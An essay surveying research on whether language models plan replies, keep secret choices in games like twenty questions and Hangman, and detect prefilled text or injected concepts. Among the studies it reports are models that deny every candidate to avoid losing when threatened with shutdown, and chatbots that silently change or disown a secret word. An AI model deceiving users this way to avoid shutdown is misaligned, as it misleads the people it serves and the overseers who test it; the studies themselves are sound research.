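The fall didn't reflect a fixed limit of the models. In another task, the prompt listed the connections in a network, and the model had to write a route from a start point to a goal. For routes with two intermediate stops, the hidden states before the answer contained more information about the second stop than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to a person working backwards from the goal.

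Each network also had two correct routes and a dead end. When the model wrote one correct route, its earlier hidden states contained information about the other. For short routes, the hidden states shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct route as with the dead end, and for longer routes 1.45 times as much. A researcher who could read the unused route from the hidden states would be wrong to conclude that the model was about to write it.

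Foresight in written reasoning also appears to be short. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes on the reasoning of Qwen3-32B and of a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained with rewards on the same kinds of task. Even for the 7-billion-parameter model, the probes' five best guesses generally included the right token more than half the time only for the next two tokens. The probes predicted tokens further ahead only where the reasoning followed a rigid pattern.

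One such task asked whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a list. The specially trained model counted through the list in writing. The probe gave the correct answer a probability of about .5, which is chance, until the model had processed the last digit, and .97 immediately afterwards. The model evidently worked out the answer through the written steps and did not have it at the start.

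For questions about common knowledge, Xu and colleagues could often read a likely answer near the beginning of the model's reasoning. But this early reading was usually less accurate than the answer the model gave when they made it reply without reasoning. They interpret the early reading as a rough impression of the answer, not a plan for reaching it.

### What the prompt reveals about the whole reply

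*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion. They trained probes on the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the probes predicted better than chance the length of the reply, the number of steps in a solution, the animal in a story and the answer at the end of an explanation. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the rank correlation between predicted and actual length was 0.85, and 0.64 when the test prompts came from a different dataset from the training prompts.

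A reply's length can be predictable even if none of its words are. A request for an essay on the fall of Rome will get a longer reply than a request for the capital of France, and a hidden state that represents the request well will reflect that difference. In the digit-counting task, Xu and colleagues' probes predicted the length of the reasoning well, but only because longer lists take longer to count. In many other tasks, where the prompt gave no such clue, the predictions were unreliable. The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest, because the prompt is often enough to predict a reply's broad features but usually not its exact course.

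The animal in a story looks more like a choice the model has made in advance, but as with refusals, the probe may only be detecting what the prompt makes likely. If a story begins beside a pond, "duck" is a good guess whether or not the model has already picked an animal.

To test whether models use the information such a probe reads, Hanna and Ameisen changed the hidden states in a version of the animal task. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. In Llama-3-8B, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted which of four common animals would appear with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7 at nearly every layer. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the hidden states at that position with ones from a prompt that had led to a different animal. That animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases in every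 model, and most of the time the original animal didn't change.

The replacement left the rest of the prompt untouched, so the models could still work out a suitable animal from the story's first sentence. The result therefore doesn't rule out a choice spread over several positions. It does show that the information the probe read seldom determined the animal. The sentences also showed little sign of preparation. One model wrote about a "small, curious fox", but "small, curious" would suit many animals.

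### Plans that don't show in the next token

A researcher can also make the opposite mistake, because a plan can exist without affecting the distribution at a given position. Haiku's two lines about the carrot both begin "His hunger was", then one continues "like a starving rabbit" and the other "a powerful habit". Suppose that "His" has a probability of .8 at the start of the line whether the model plans to end on "rabbit" or "habit". A researcher who suppressed "rabbit" and looked only at the first token would see no change and might conclude that there was no plan. After "His hunger was", however, suppressing "rabbit" could greatly raise the probability of "a".

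Hanna and Ameisen's definition requires a plan to influence at least one word before its target, but one is enough. Nainani and colleagues use a stricter test that requires a change in the very next token, so their method would miss such a plan at the start of the line. It could still find the plan later, once the wording began to depend on it.

Even when the distribution reflects a plan, it may not show which one. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active in Haiku before the second line began, so the model was representing two candidate endings at that point. If the program randomly drew "a" after "His hunger was", that draw might make "habit" the easier ending and so help determine the rhyme.

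## Does a model hold on to a choice it has not written down?

A secret in a guessing game has to last for a whole conversation, much longer than the roughly ten tokens that a plan for a rhyme has to last. In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with up to twenty yes-or-no questions. A chatbot in the first role usually writes that it has thought of something without naming it. If it has chosen an object, the choice is recorded only in its hidden states.

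### The twenty-questions argument

Shanahan and colleagues use this game to argue that the chatbot hasn't chosen anything. Their argument has four steps.

1. The chatbot writes that it has thought of an object and answers the questions consistently.
2. The player gives up and asks for the object. The chatbot names one that fits all its answers, say a piano.
3. The player has the program generate this last reply again, leaving the rest of the conversation unchanged. Sometimes the chatbot now names a different object that also fits, say a guitar.
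4. If the chatbot had settled on the piano at the start, it would have named the piano every time. It therefore never settled on an object.

On this account, the chatbot makes up each answer as it goes and only makes sure it fits the earlier ones. Each new answer shrinks the set of objects that still fit. Shanahan and colleagues describe these objects as existing "in superposition", a term from quantum physics that here just means a probability distribution over them.

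They give the same account of the character a chatbot plays, comparing the chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre. An actor studies a role before the performance, while an improviser works out who the character is on stage. In their account, the chatbot also starts with many possible characters and narrows them down as the conversation goes on.

Shanahan acknowledges in *Large Language Models*, an overview of his own work, that much of this picture comes from *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus. Janus compares a model trained only on prediction to the laws of physics, and the characters in its text to things that obey those laws. When a student fails an exam, we attribute the failure to the student, not to the laws of physics. Similarly, a character's beliefs and goals needn't belong to the model. A page or two of text leaves most of the character's world open,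 and the model fills in details only when the text needs them.

However, extending the claim from objects to characters requires separate evidence. A post-trained assistant might name a different object in each version of the reply and still be the same polite assistant. Shanahan and colleagues were mainly discussing base models, whose characters vary much more.

### What the changing answer rules out

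The weights and the earlier text haven't changed, so the second version of the last reply starts from the same hidden states as the first. Those states can't have contained a choice of the piano the first time and the guitar the second.

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) uses this point to criticise experiments that ask a model what it chose earlier and treat the reply as a report of that choice. Suppose a model plays a game in which it has to reveal a secret number, and the program uses greedy decoding until the reveal and random sampling after that. Every game is identical up to the last question, so any differences in the revealed numbers must come from the random sampling.

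This variation rules out a binding choice, meaning a state that guarantees which object the chatbot will name. The hidden states might still have represented the piano as a clear favourite that was occasionally not sampled, like "Canberra" with its probability of .97. If the chatbot names the piano in 97 of 100 draws, the other three are weak evidence that it had nothing in mind. A favourite is enough for a disposition to name the piano, but not for an intention, which is supposed to commit its holder.

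Shkolnikov measured how widely the answers spread in Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model was given ten numbered options and told to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When later asked which option it had chosen, the model gave answers spread across all ten.

In a second version, the prompt also stated the secret choice, for example "index 8", and the models gave about 99.9% of their answer probability to that option. In a third version, the program drew a choice from the model's distribution and wrote it into the conversation. The model's later answers favoured that choice about 99% of the time. The models could evidently keep track of a secret, but only after it had appeared in the text.

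In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), a model is asked to pick a secret word from a numbered list, and a special instruction at various points in the game makes it give the word's number. The number changed during the game, which the paper interprets as a change in the model's belief about its secret. Shkolnikov found similar changes when the text contained no choice and almost none when it did. The simplest explanation is that the model had no earlier belief to change and picked an option each time someone asked.

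### Greedy decoding and stored choices

Greedy decoding makes the regeneration test useless, because the same text always leads to the same reply. The chatbot names the piano every time, but it might still have named a ship if the player had asked different questions.

A better test is to copy the conversation just after the chatbot writes that it has thought of an object, then ask different questions in each copy. A real choice shouldn't depend on what the other player asks later. If one copy ends with a piano and another with a ship, the chatbot hadn't chosen either when the conversation was copied.

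If every copy ends with the piano, the hidden states at "I've thought of something" may store the piano, and later positions can read them through attention. Or the model may compute only at the end that a piano is the most likely object for someone to think of. Replacing those early hidden states with ones from another conversation could distinguish these explanations, as it did for rhymes at the line break. None of the secret-keeping studies discussed here ran that test.

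If a model stored a choice in this way, every conversation with exactly the same opening would contain the same choice, because the hidden states would be the same. Two conversations could contain different choices only if their text differed, for example if one chatbot wrote "Ready!" and the other wrote "I've got one". Shkolnikov's "DONE" rules out such differences in wording.

### Secret numbers

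Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models with a simpler game. Each conversation asked the model to think of a whole number from 1 to $n$ and then asked about one number, such as "Is the number you're thinking of 4?" If the model honestly reports a number it has already chosen, the chances of a "yes" to each number $i$ must add up to one:

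$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{yes} \mid i) = 1$$

They asked about each number 200 times. With ten numbers, the total was below 0.05 for 11 of the 17 models, which almost always denied every number. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o reached 1.085, but this seems to be a coincidence, because its total was 2.18 with three numbers and 0.08 with twenty. With only two, it denied both every time.

These denials show that the answers don't fit together as reports of a single choice. Passing the test would prove much less, because a model can pass without ever picking a number. Suppose 30% of people think of 7 and the rest spread their choices over the other nine numbers. A model that perfectly forecast people's answers would say "yes" to 7 in 30% of conversations, and its total would be one. A model that gives its single best guess would deny every number, since each is probably wrong. The low totals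 may therefore come from training that favours best guesses, as in the coin example, more than from any difference in what the model remembers.

At a temperature of 0.1, the same GPT-4o said "yes" to 7 in 89.5% of trials and to 6 in 8.5%, and it almost never accepted another number. This is better described as a standing preference for 7 than as a number the model picked for this game, because it would make the same choice in nearly every conversation that begins this way.

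Huang and colleagues also played a longer game, in which GPT-4o answered up to 250 questions about the size, weight and other properties of a secret object. It contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average and finished only 13.5% of games without a contradiction. They attribute this to the model not having stored an object. But when they told the model the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, it still finished only 27.5% of games, so most of the failures must have had another cause, such as errors in comparing objects.

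Consistent answers can also wrongly suggest that a model has made a choice. The benchmark *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) includes a version of twenty questions that the model loses if its answers contradict one another. A model that keeps track of its earlier answers can win this game without choosing a word.

### Hosting Hangman

In Hangman, the host chooses a secret word and shows where each correctly guessed letter appears. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had four open models host the game and copied each conversation after four turns. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked whether the secret was one of five specific words, naming one at a time. All five fitted the game so far, and one was the revealed word. To pass, the model had to confirm the revealed word and reject the other four. They ran 50 games for each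 setting at a temperature of 0.3.

The models can reason before each reply, but a standard chat interface discards that reasoning before the next turn. Baldelli and colleagues compared this arrangement with one that kept all the earlier reasoning and one that kept a short private note. After each turn, the model rewrote the note in a separate step, and the program inserted it into the next prompt, hidden from the player. The table shows the share of games in which the model passed.

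| Model | Reasoning discarded | All reasoning kept | Private note |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |

A typical note listed the secret word, the letters guessed and the remaining lives. It usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of what the full reasoning needed. Four existing memory systems scored between 0% and 14%, because they store and retrieve parts of the visible conversation and the secret had never appeared in it. Letting the model decide when to update the note worked less well than updating it after every turn.

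Without a note, GPT-OSS-20B tended to deny every word, including the one it had just revealed in another copy, while GPT-OSS-120B often confirmed several. These models answered the same questions well when the secret was in a note, so the format of the questions can't explain most of the failures. A denial alone, though, could come from the same bias towards "no" as in the number game.

The private note helped less in a second game, where the model played a patient with a hidden illness and a medical student asked about symptoms. GPT-OSS-120B's score rose from 26% to 96%, but Qwen3-32B's rose only from 12% to 18%. Qwen3-32B often revealed the illness in the visible conversation, which counted as a failure even if it remembered the illness.

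Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that no model limited to the visible conversation can host such a game properly. Suppose the conversation so far fits both "planet" and "python", and the player guesses "a". The correct reply is yes for "planet" and no for "python". But the model's input is the same in both cases, so its distribution over replies is also the same and can't be right in both.

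The proof assumes that the secret could have been either word, so it rules out only a secret that differs between two games with identical visible text. A program that always played "planet" would answer every guess correctly, even though the visible conversation would still fit other words until late in the game. This exception has some practical relevance, because GPT-OSS-120B revealed "planet" more often than any other word.

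### Secrets in hidden reasoning

A reasoning model can write down its choice where the user doesn't see it. Shanahan and colleagues noted in 2023 that a hidden monologue recording the object would easily solve the problem. Whether this works depends on how long the program keeps the monologue.

Baldelli and colleagues give an example from Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025. A summary of the model's reasoning showed that it had chosen "GALAXY" as its Hangman word. When the user asked whether the word contained an "A", the next summary gave the word as "JUNGLE", and the model replied that there was no "A". The model had chosen a definite word in the first turn, but the text that recorded it was gone by the second. In the same demonstration, ChatGPT and Claude also played as if they had a word, then said when challenged that they had none.

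The same dependence on text explains why reasoning models did poorly in Huang's number game but well on a mental-arithmetic trick. In the number game, DeepSeek-R1 had a "yes" total of 0.64 and QwQ-32B had 0.005. In the trick, the model thinks of four numbers, follows instructions to rearrange and remove them, and ends with two numbers that should match. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all 150 trials and o3-mini in 96.7%, while no model without written reasoning exceeded 26%. The trick works for any starting numbers, so a model can wait until the final question to pick four and then work through the steps in writing.

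A written choice also lets researchers check whether a model misreports its secret. In *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026), models played a guessing game in which they had to write their selected object in a labelled field at every turn. The researchers then copied the game and asked about a different candidate in each copy. With no mention of losing in the prompt, none of the three models ever denied all the candidates. Adding a rule that the model lost if it confirmed its object raised the rate to at most 1.28%. When the prompt included a threat to shut the model down if it lost, Qwen-3-235B denied all the candidates in 42% of games and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 26.72%, while GPT-4o still never did.

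Marioriyad and colleagues count these denials as deception. The case for this is stronger than in ordinary Hangman, where a model that denies every word may have no word to lie about. But the measure uses only the yes-or-no answers, so it would also count a model as deceptive if it wrote a new object in the field in each copy and then answered truthfully about that object.

### No fact yet, or a hidden fact?

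Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to name a piano or a guitar when the player gives up. If it has already written "piano" in a private note, the player is uncertain about a choice that already exists, and reading the note would reveal it. If there is no note, even someone who knew every weight and hidden state would still give each object a one-half chance.

We can distinguish the two cases by generating the reply again. The chatbot should name the piano every time if it has the note, but without the note, two independent replies will disagree half the time, like two verdicts from the undecided assessor in the business-plan example.

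In the second case, the chatbot hasn't chosen an object yet. The spread-out distribution therefore describes the chatbot's dispositions, meaning which objects it could still name and how likely each one is, and not doubt about a choice it has already made. The answers it has already given limit these dispositions. If the player guesses "piano" and the chatbot replies "That's right", this reply makes the piano the answer.

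In practice, a model sticks to a choice once it is written down, even if the model didn't make that choice. In Shkolnikov's experiment, models stuck to an option assigned by the prompt at least as reliably as to one drawn from their own distribution.

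## Can a model tell what it meant to say from words put in its mouth?

Models keep to a secret choice even when someone else wrote it into the conversation, so they might accept anything in their own replies as what they meant to say. Researchers can test this by prefilling a reply with a word the model was very unlikely to write, then asking the model whether it meant to say it. To answer correctly, the model needs some information about what it would otherwise have said.

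### A forced word

Lindsey (2026) ran this test on Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, whose results Anthropic first published in 2025. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word it thought about while reading. Lindsey then filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically called it an accident.

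Lindsey then tried to make the models accept the word by changing their hidden states, a technique Lindsey calls concept injection. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the hidden state just before the reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. Adding this vector to the hidden states at the sentence, which comes before the forced word, made Claude Opus 4.1 accept "bread" as intentional more often. The model also invented a reason why bread had come to mind, and in one example it then backed away from the reason as too strange.

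The experiment used 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the replies. Opus 4.1 disowned the forced word less often when Lindsey injected the vector for that word than when Lindsey injected the vector for another random word as a control. The concept had to be present before the forced word, since injecting it afterward, at the question about the accident, had no similar effect.

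In Opus 4.1, injection worked best at a layer slightly past the halfway point. Injection about two-thirds of the way through, which worked best in Lindsey's other tests, was ineffective here. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest effects, but many other Claude models showed smaller ones.

### Remembering or working it out again

A model could reach its verdict by rereading the sentence and working out afresh what it would have said, or by using attention to consult the prediction it computed at the time. Lindsey thinks the results favour the second explanation, at least for Opus 4 and 4.1, and suggests that some attention heads compare the word in the text with the one that the earlier states predicted.

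The experiment is good evidence that the verdict depends on earlier hidden states, but weaker evidence that those states contain a stored prediction. Lindsey injected "bread" at the sentence, not at the position where the model predicts its reply. The injection probably made "bread" a more likely reply, but it also left traces of bread in the model's representation of the sentence. A model that computed its verdict afresh from this altered representation would therefore also find that "bread" fits. Lindsey acknowledges many possibilities between rereading the raw text and consulting a finished prediction. Changing only the hidden state just before the reply would be a more direct test.

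Even a stored prediction would be a distribution, which doesn't record which word was chosen. In the example of Australia's capital, a model checking against its prediction should accept "Canberra" even if someone forced the word into the reply, and reject "Sydney" even if the program drew it without interference. This check can show whether a word was likely, but not whether the program drew it or someone inserted it.

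### Lower entropy on its own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs that models recognise their own writing without being asked. They start from Janus's view of a base model as a simulator of many characters, and suggest that post-training moves a model towards "enaction", in which it treats the assistant's words as its own actions.

Their main measure is the entropy of the next-token distribution while a model reads a text, reported in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Across several families of post-trained models, entropy was 3 to 4 times lower on a model's own text than on other text. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web pages.

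Web pages differ from chat replies in much more than who wrote them. In a fairer comparison, five post-trained models answered the same 20 questions, and each model then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The gap was close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 nats for those with about 70 billion. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B had almost the same entropy on the post-trained version's answers as on those of other models.

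Checkpoints from the training of OLMo-3 32B show that the base model had no gap. After training on sample answers, the model had lower entropy on its own text only when that text appeared in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences extended the effect to the user's turn and to plain text, and training with rewards widened the gap further.

The model doesn't need to recognise an author to show this effect. The surprise of a token is $S = -\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. When a model samples its own text at temperature 1, the average surprise equals the entropy $H$. Text by another writer tends to be more surprising. To see how surprise affects the next distribution, Asvin G. and Lindsey added single tokens to fixed texts and measured the new entropy $H'$. The results roughly followed

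$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

Entropy rose after a token that was more surprising than expected and fell after a less surprising one. The value of $a$ was similar in chats and on web pages, but $\beta$ was near zero on web pages and strongly negative in chats. So in chats, entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

Asvin G. and Lindsey also found directions in the hidden states that track surprise. Pushing the hidden states towards high surprise raised the entropy, so this information has a causal role. A model that simply becomes more confident when its recent predictions have been good would show at least part of the self-recognition effect. The two researchers think that style, character and stored intentions may also contribute, but they don't know how much.

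### Does the model choose a topic before it writes?

Asvin G. and Lindsey next used eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". They drew 50 replies to each at temperature 1 from a base model and its post-trained version. On every prompt, the post-trained model's replies covered fewer topics, and its most common topic came up more often than the base model's did. They conclude that the post-trained model commits to a topic before its first token.

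If most of a model's sampled replies are about one topic, they show that the model is strongly disposed to choose that topic, but not when it chose it. Suppose a model opens with "A food I find interesting is" and gives "pizza" a probability of .9 at the next position. About 45 of 50 replies will then be about pizza, even if the model computed nothing about pizza until it reached that position. GPT-4o's preference for the number 7 was ambiguous in the same way.

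In a second experiment, the researchers forced the topic. They took the opening "Haggis is" from the model's own answer to "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting" and also placed it after the open prompt about food. They then measured entropy over the rest of the reply, up to token 300. In all eight topic areas, the post-trained model had higher entropy when the opening followed the open prompt than when it followed the specific one. The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because the opening narrowed the open question.

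We would expect this result if the model had planned to discuss another food. But an unlikely opening raises entropy whether or not the model had a plan.

In their third experiment, Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to judge whether researchers had written the start of its reply, and told it the chance was 50%. The model had to answer the question, examine its answer and end with "PREFILLED" or "NOT PREFILLED". Once the answer was complete, the researchers replaced the stored states for the user's prompt with those from the paired prompt.

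When the researchers swapped in the states from the haggis prompt, the model could wrongly label a food it had freely chosen as prefilled. They produced this mistake in all eight topic areas, although the best moment for the swap varied. The swap also worked in reverse, on answers that had been prefilled. In the five areas where short prefills were reliably detected, the model gave the token "PREFILLED" a probability of .56 to .99. Swapping in the states from the matching specific prompt lowered that probability to below .01 in four areas and to .16 in the fifth.

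The verdict is therefore also a next-token probability. Using the probability this way is fairly safe, because the instructions allowed only two verdicts and each begins with a different token. Still, a probability of .56 means only that the model was slightly more likely to write "PREFILLED" than anything else.

A more serious problem is that the swap replaced the question along with any stored choice. If the prompt's states come from "Describe haggis" and the answer is about pizza, the answer looks wrong because it doesn't match the question. A model that had never chosen a food in advance could change its verdict for the same reason. Changing the last word of a poem's first line raised the same difficulty in the rhyme experiments. Lindsey's forced-word test is more specific because it adds one concept and leaves the sentence in place.

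The swap does show that the verdict depends on comparing the prompt's states with the answer, and that the model can make this comparison after answering. The comparison doesn't seem to use the surprise signal. When Asvin G. and Lindsey applied only the part of the change along the directions for surprise and entropy, the verdict stayed the same. Applying the rest of the change reproduced the whole effect.

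The reasons the model gives may have little to do with this comparison. In one transcript, it correctly detected a prefill about a colour and explained that the first sentence was "a bit more poetic than my usual tone".

### Noticing more ordinary tampering

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested prefills that are harder to spot than "bread". They used questions of taste, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept those that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier reply. Afterwards they asked the model whether any of the assistant's text had come from someone else.

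Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these prefills, depending on where they were, and never flagged its own text as prefilled. Its balanced accuracy was therefore at most about 68%, the average of 35% and 100%, compared with 50% for guessing. With the most helpful instructions, it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning, so the lower figures partly reflect how the researchers asked.

A model may also return to its usual preference without noticing that anyone has interfered. When Wang and colleagues inserted a complete earlier reply, Opus 4.5 did this in 28% of cases. When they wrote only the start of its answer, it identified the text as foreign but still went along with it in 28% of cases. Across models, the ability to notice foreign text was almost uncorrelated with the ability to return to the usual preference. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether a model disowned the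 text, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether it returned to its usual one.

The answers about authorship were less reliable on longer programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded than if it had failed. In some transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in GPT-5.2's messages, and removing them substantially changed the results. A model can judge authorship from the work's success or from leftover tags without consulting what it had been about to write.

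*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) changed words while 19 open models were writing and didn't ask the models about the changes. Whenever a model wrote "the", the program replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf". Each model went through 10,100 trials. Surprise and entropy rose after the swaps in every model, but fewer than 0.1% of the affected replies stated that a word had been substituted.

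In 1% to 46% of replies, models remarked that a word was out of place. When Gemma 4 31B was asked for the capital of Australia and the program swapped in "canoe", the model wrote "Canoeberra is canoeberra" and then corrected itself to Canberra. The program caused the error, although the correction looks like someone fixing a slip of the tongue. In other replies, models blamed a typo or a mistake in the user's question, or presented the odd word as a deliberate joke.

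The rise in entropy doesn't mean the models noticed the tampering, since a nonsensical word makes any text harder to predict. The test was also severe, because the program kept replacing words even when a model tried to discuss the problem. Cetoli tested no models with more than 72 billion parameters, so the low rates may not hold for the strongest current models.

### Doubts about concept injection

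The forced-word experiment depends on concept injection, and critics have questioned what models detect when researchers use it. Most of the debate concerns another of Lindsey's tests, in which researchers tell the model that they may inject a "thought" and ask whether it detects one. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the right concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never reported one.

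*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated this test on Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent replies, but correctly named the concept in at most 13.9%. Of Qwen's wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Stopping the injection before the reply began barely changed how often Qwen reported one, but at later layers Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without identifying it, and that continued injection then pushes them towards the right word.

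This finding counts against the idea that models can generally read the content of their own hidden states. It doesn't directly undermine the forced-word test, where a matching concept worked better than a random one. The two tests were also sensitive to different layers in Opus 4.1.

*Introspection or entropy?*, an online essay on 14 open models, offers a simpler explanation. It reports that injection tends to shrink the difference between the logits of "yes" and "no", whatever the question. Models normally answer "no" when asked about injected thoughts, so a smaller difference makes "yes" more likely. The models were also about as likely to say they had detected a thought about oceans when the injected concept was very different, such as masquerades, as when it was oceans.

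Lindsey checked that injection didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions, but the essay points out that this check can miss a change in the logits. For example, suppose injection raises the logit of "yes" by 2 relative to "no" on two questions (the figures are invented).

| Question | Logit of "yes" minus "no" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Is the Earth flat? | −10 to −8 | .00005 to .0003 |
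| Do you detect an injected thought? | −1 to 1 | .27 to .73 |

The change in the logits is the same, but only the second answer would flip. But in the essay's own results, some models shifted much more on the question about injected thoughts than on factual questions, while others did the reverse.

The results of two later studies are hard to explain by a general push towards "yes". In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of concepts that Gemma3-27B detected well and injected the difference between their vectors, once in each direction. If a single direction produced "yes", the opposite direction should not, but the model reported an injection both times for 23.3% of the pairs.

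In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) changed the task so that "yes" wasn't an option. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled words, or nowhere, and asked which word was affected. They took the answer from the logits at the first output position. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters chose the right word 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers had selected concepts that the models could locate well, so the rates would be lower for typical concepts.

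But a model can locate a disturbance without knowing its cause. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which the prompt's text, rather than an injection, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often classified these trials as injections too, even when the instructions explained the difference. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models are detecting something unusual rather than monitoring their own hidden states. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an unusual internal change can count as introspection, provided the report depends on the change in the right way.

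A model could flag the forced word as unintended just by checking for anything unusual. "Bread" is a strange response to a sentence about a painting, so the model could flag it without any record of the word it would have chosen.

### A detection that the written answer denies

When Lindsey told Opus 4.1 to think about aquariums while copying an unrelated sentence, the representation of aquariums faded by the last layer. The same happened to the representation of "seven" when Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked out a sum while copying text. Signs that a model has detected an injection may also fade this way.

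In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during an opening exchange, removed it, and then asked whether the model detected an injected thought. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, a difference that would take tens of thousands of sampled replies to measure. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one, so the model would still usually write "no" after an injection.

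The logit lens showed a much stronger signal inside the model. With an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell sharply in the last few layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in replies in which their models denied any injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection.

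A small shift in probability needs careful controls. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report that the probability of "yes" moved by less than 0.2 percentage points on factual questions with clear answers, but by up to 25.8 points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Even a change of less than 0.2 points could be large in logits. A rise from 0.001% to 0.1%, for example, is a larger change in logits than the rise from 0.8% to 39.9%. Lederman and Mahowald provide stronger evidence here because they compared ratios and found that injection lowered the ratio of "yes" to "no" on unrelated questions.

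Qwen2.5-Coder-32B also retained information about which concept the researchers had injected. When they asked it to pick the concept from a shuffled list of nine, its probabilities under the best prompt carried 1.66 bits of information about the right answer, out of a possible 3.17. This can happen without the model recognizing an injection, because traces of the concept may persist and make one item on the list more likely. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The effect of the explanatory document varied, and in Llama-3.3-70B it made detection less accurate.

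A "yes" may lead in the middle layers without being an answer the model was about to give, as with "steward". But some evidence suggests that post-training suppresses such answers. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusals from Gemma3-27B's hidden states, the model detected 63.8% of injections instead of 10.8%, while its false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suggest that models learn in post-training to deny having thoughts or internal states. If so, a written "no" is poor evidence that the model has no information about the injection.

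## What would have to be true for a model to intend its words?

Philosophers disagree about what an intention is, so the same finding, such as a model's plan for a rhyme, can be strong evidence of intention on one account and weak evidence on another. To compare the accounts, suppose a user asks a post-trained model for a verdict on a business plan. The first token of the reply is "Unfortunately" with a probability of .8, "Congratulations" with .15 and something else with .05 (invented figures).

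### Reasons and forecasts

Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), separates expressions of intention from estimates of the future by how a speaker would justify them. A student who says "I'm going to fail this exam" may be making an estimate, and would justify it by saying that they haven't revised. A student who plans to fail can say the same words, but would justify them with a reason for failing, such as wanting to leave the school. According to *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, Anscombe doubts that this contrast is enough, since we still need to know what makes something a reason for acting.

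Anscombe also compares a shopping list with the notes of a detective who follows the shopper and records each purchase. If both include butter but the shopper bought margarine, the shopper made a mistake in buying and the detective made one in writing.

The .8 doesn't play the role of the shopper's list in either pretraining or reward training. In pretraining, the distribution works like the detective's notes. When the text has "Congratulations" and the model favoured "Unfortunately", training changes the probability, not the text. Reward training is closer to the shopper's case, because it changes what the model writes when a reply falls short of a standard. But that standard is in the scoring system, and training corrects the .8 as part of the performance.

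Anscombe defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. A driver asked "Why did you brake?" gives such a reason by answering "To let the child cross", but rejects the question by answering "My foot slipped". A driver who answers "For no particular reason" still accepts the question. According to the *Intention* entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the question does not apply if the agent is unaware of doing the thing.

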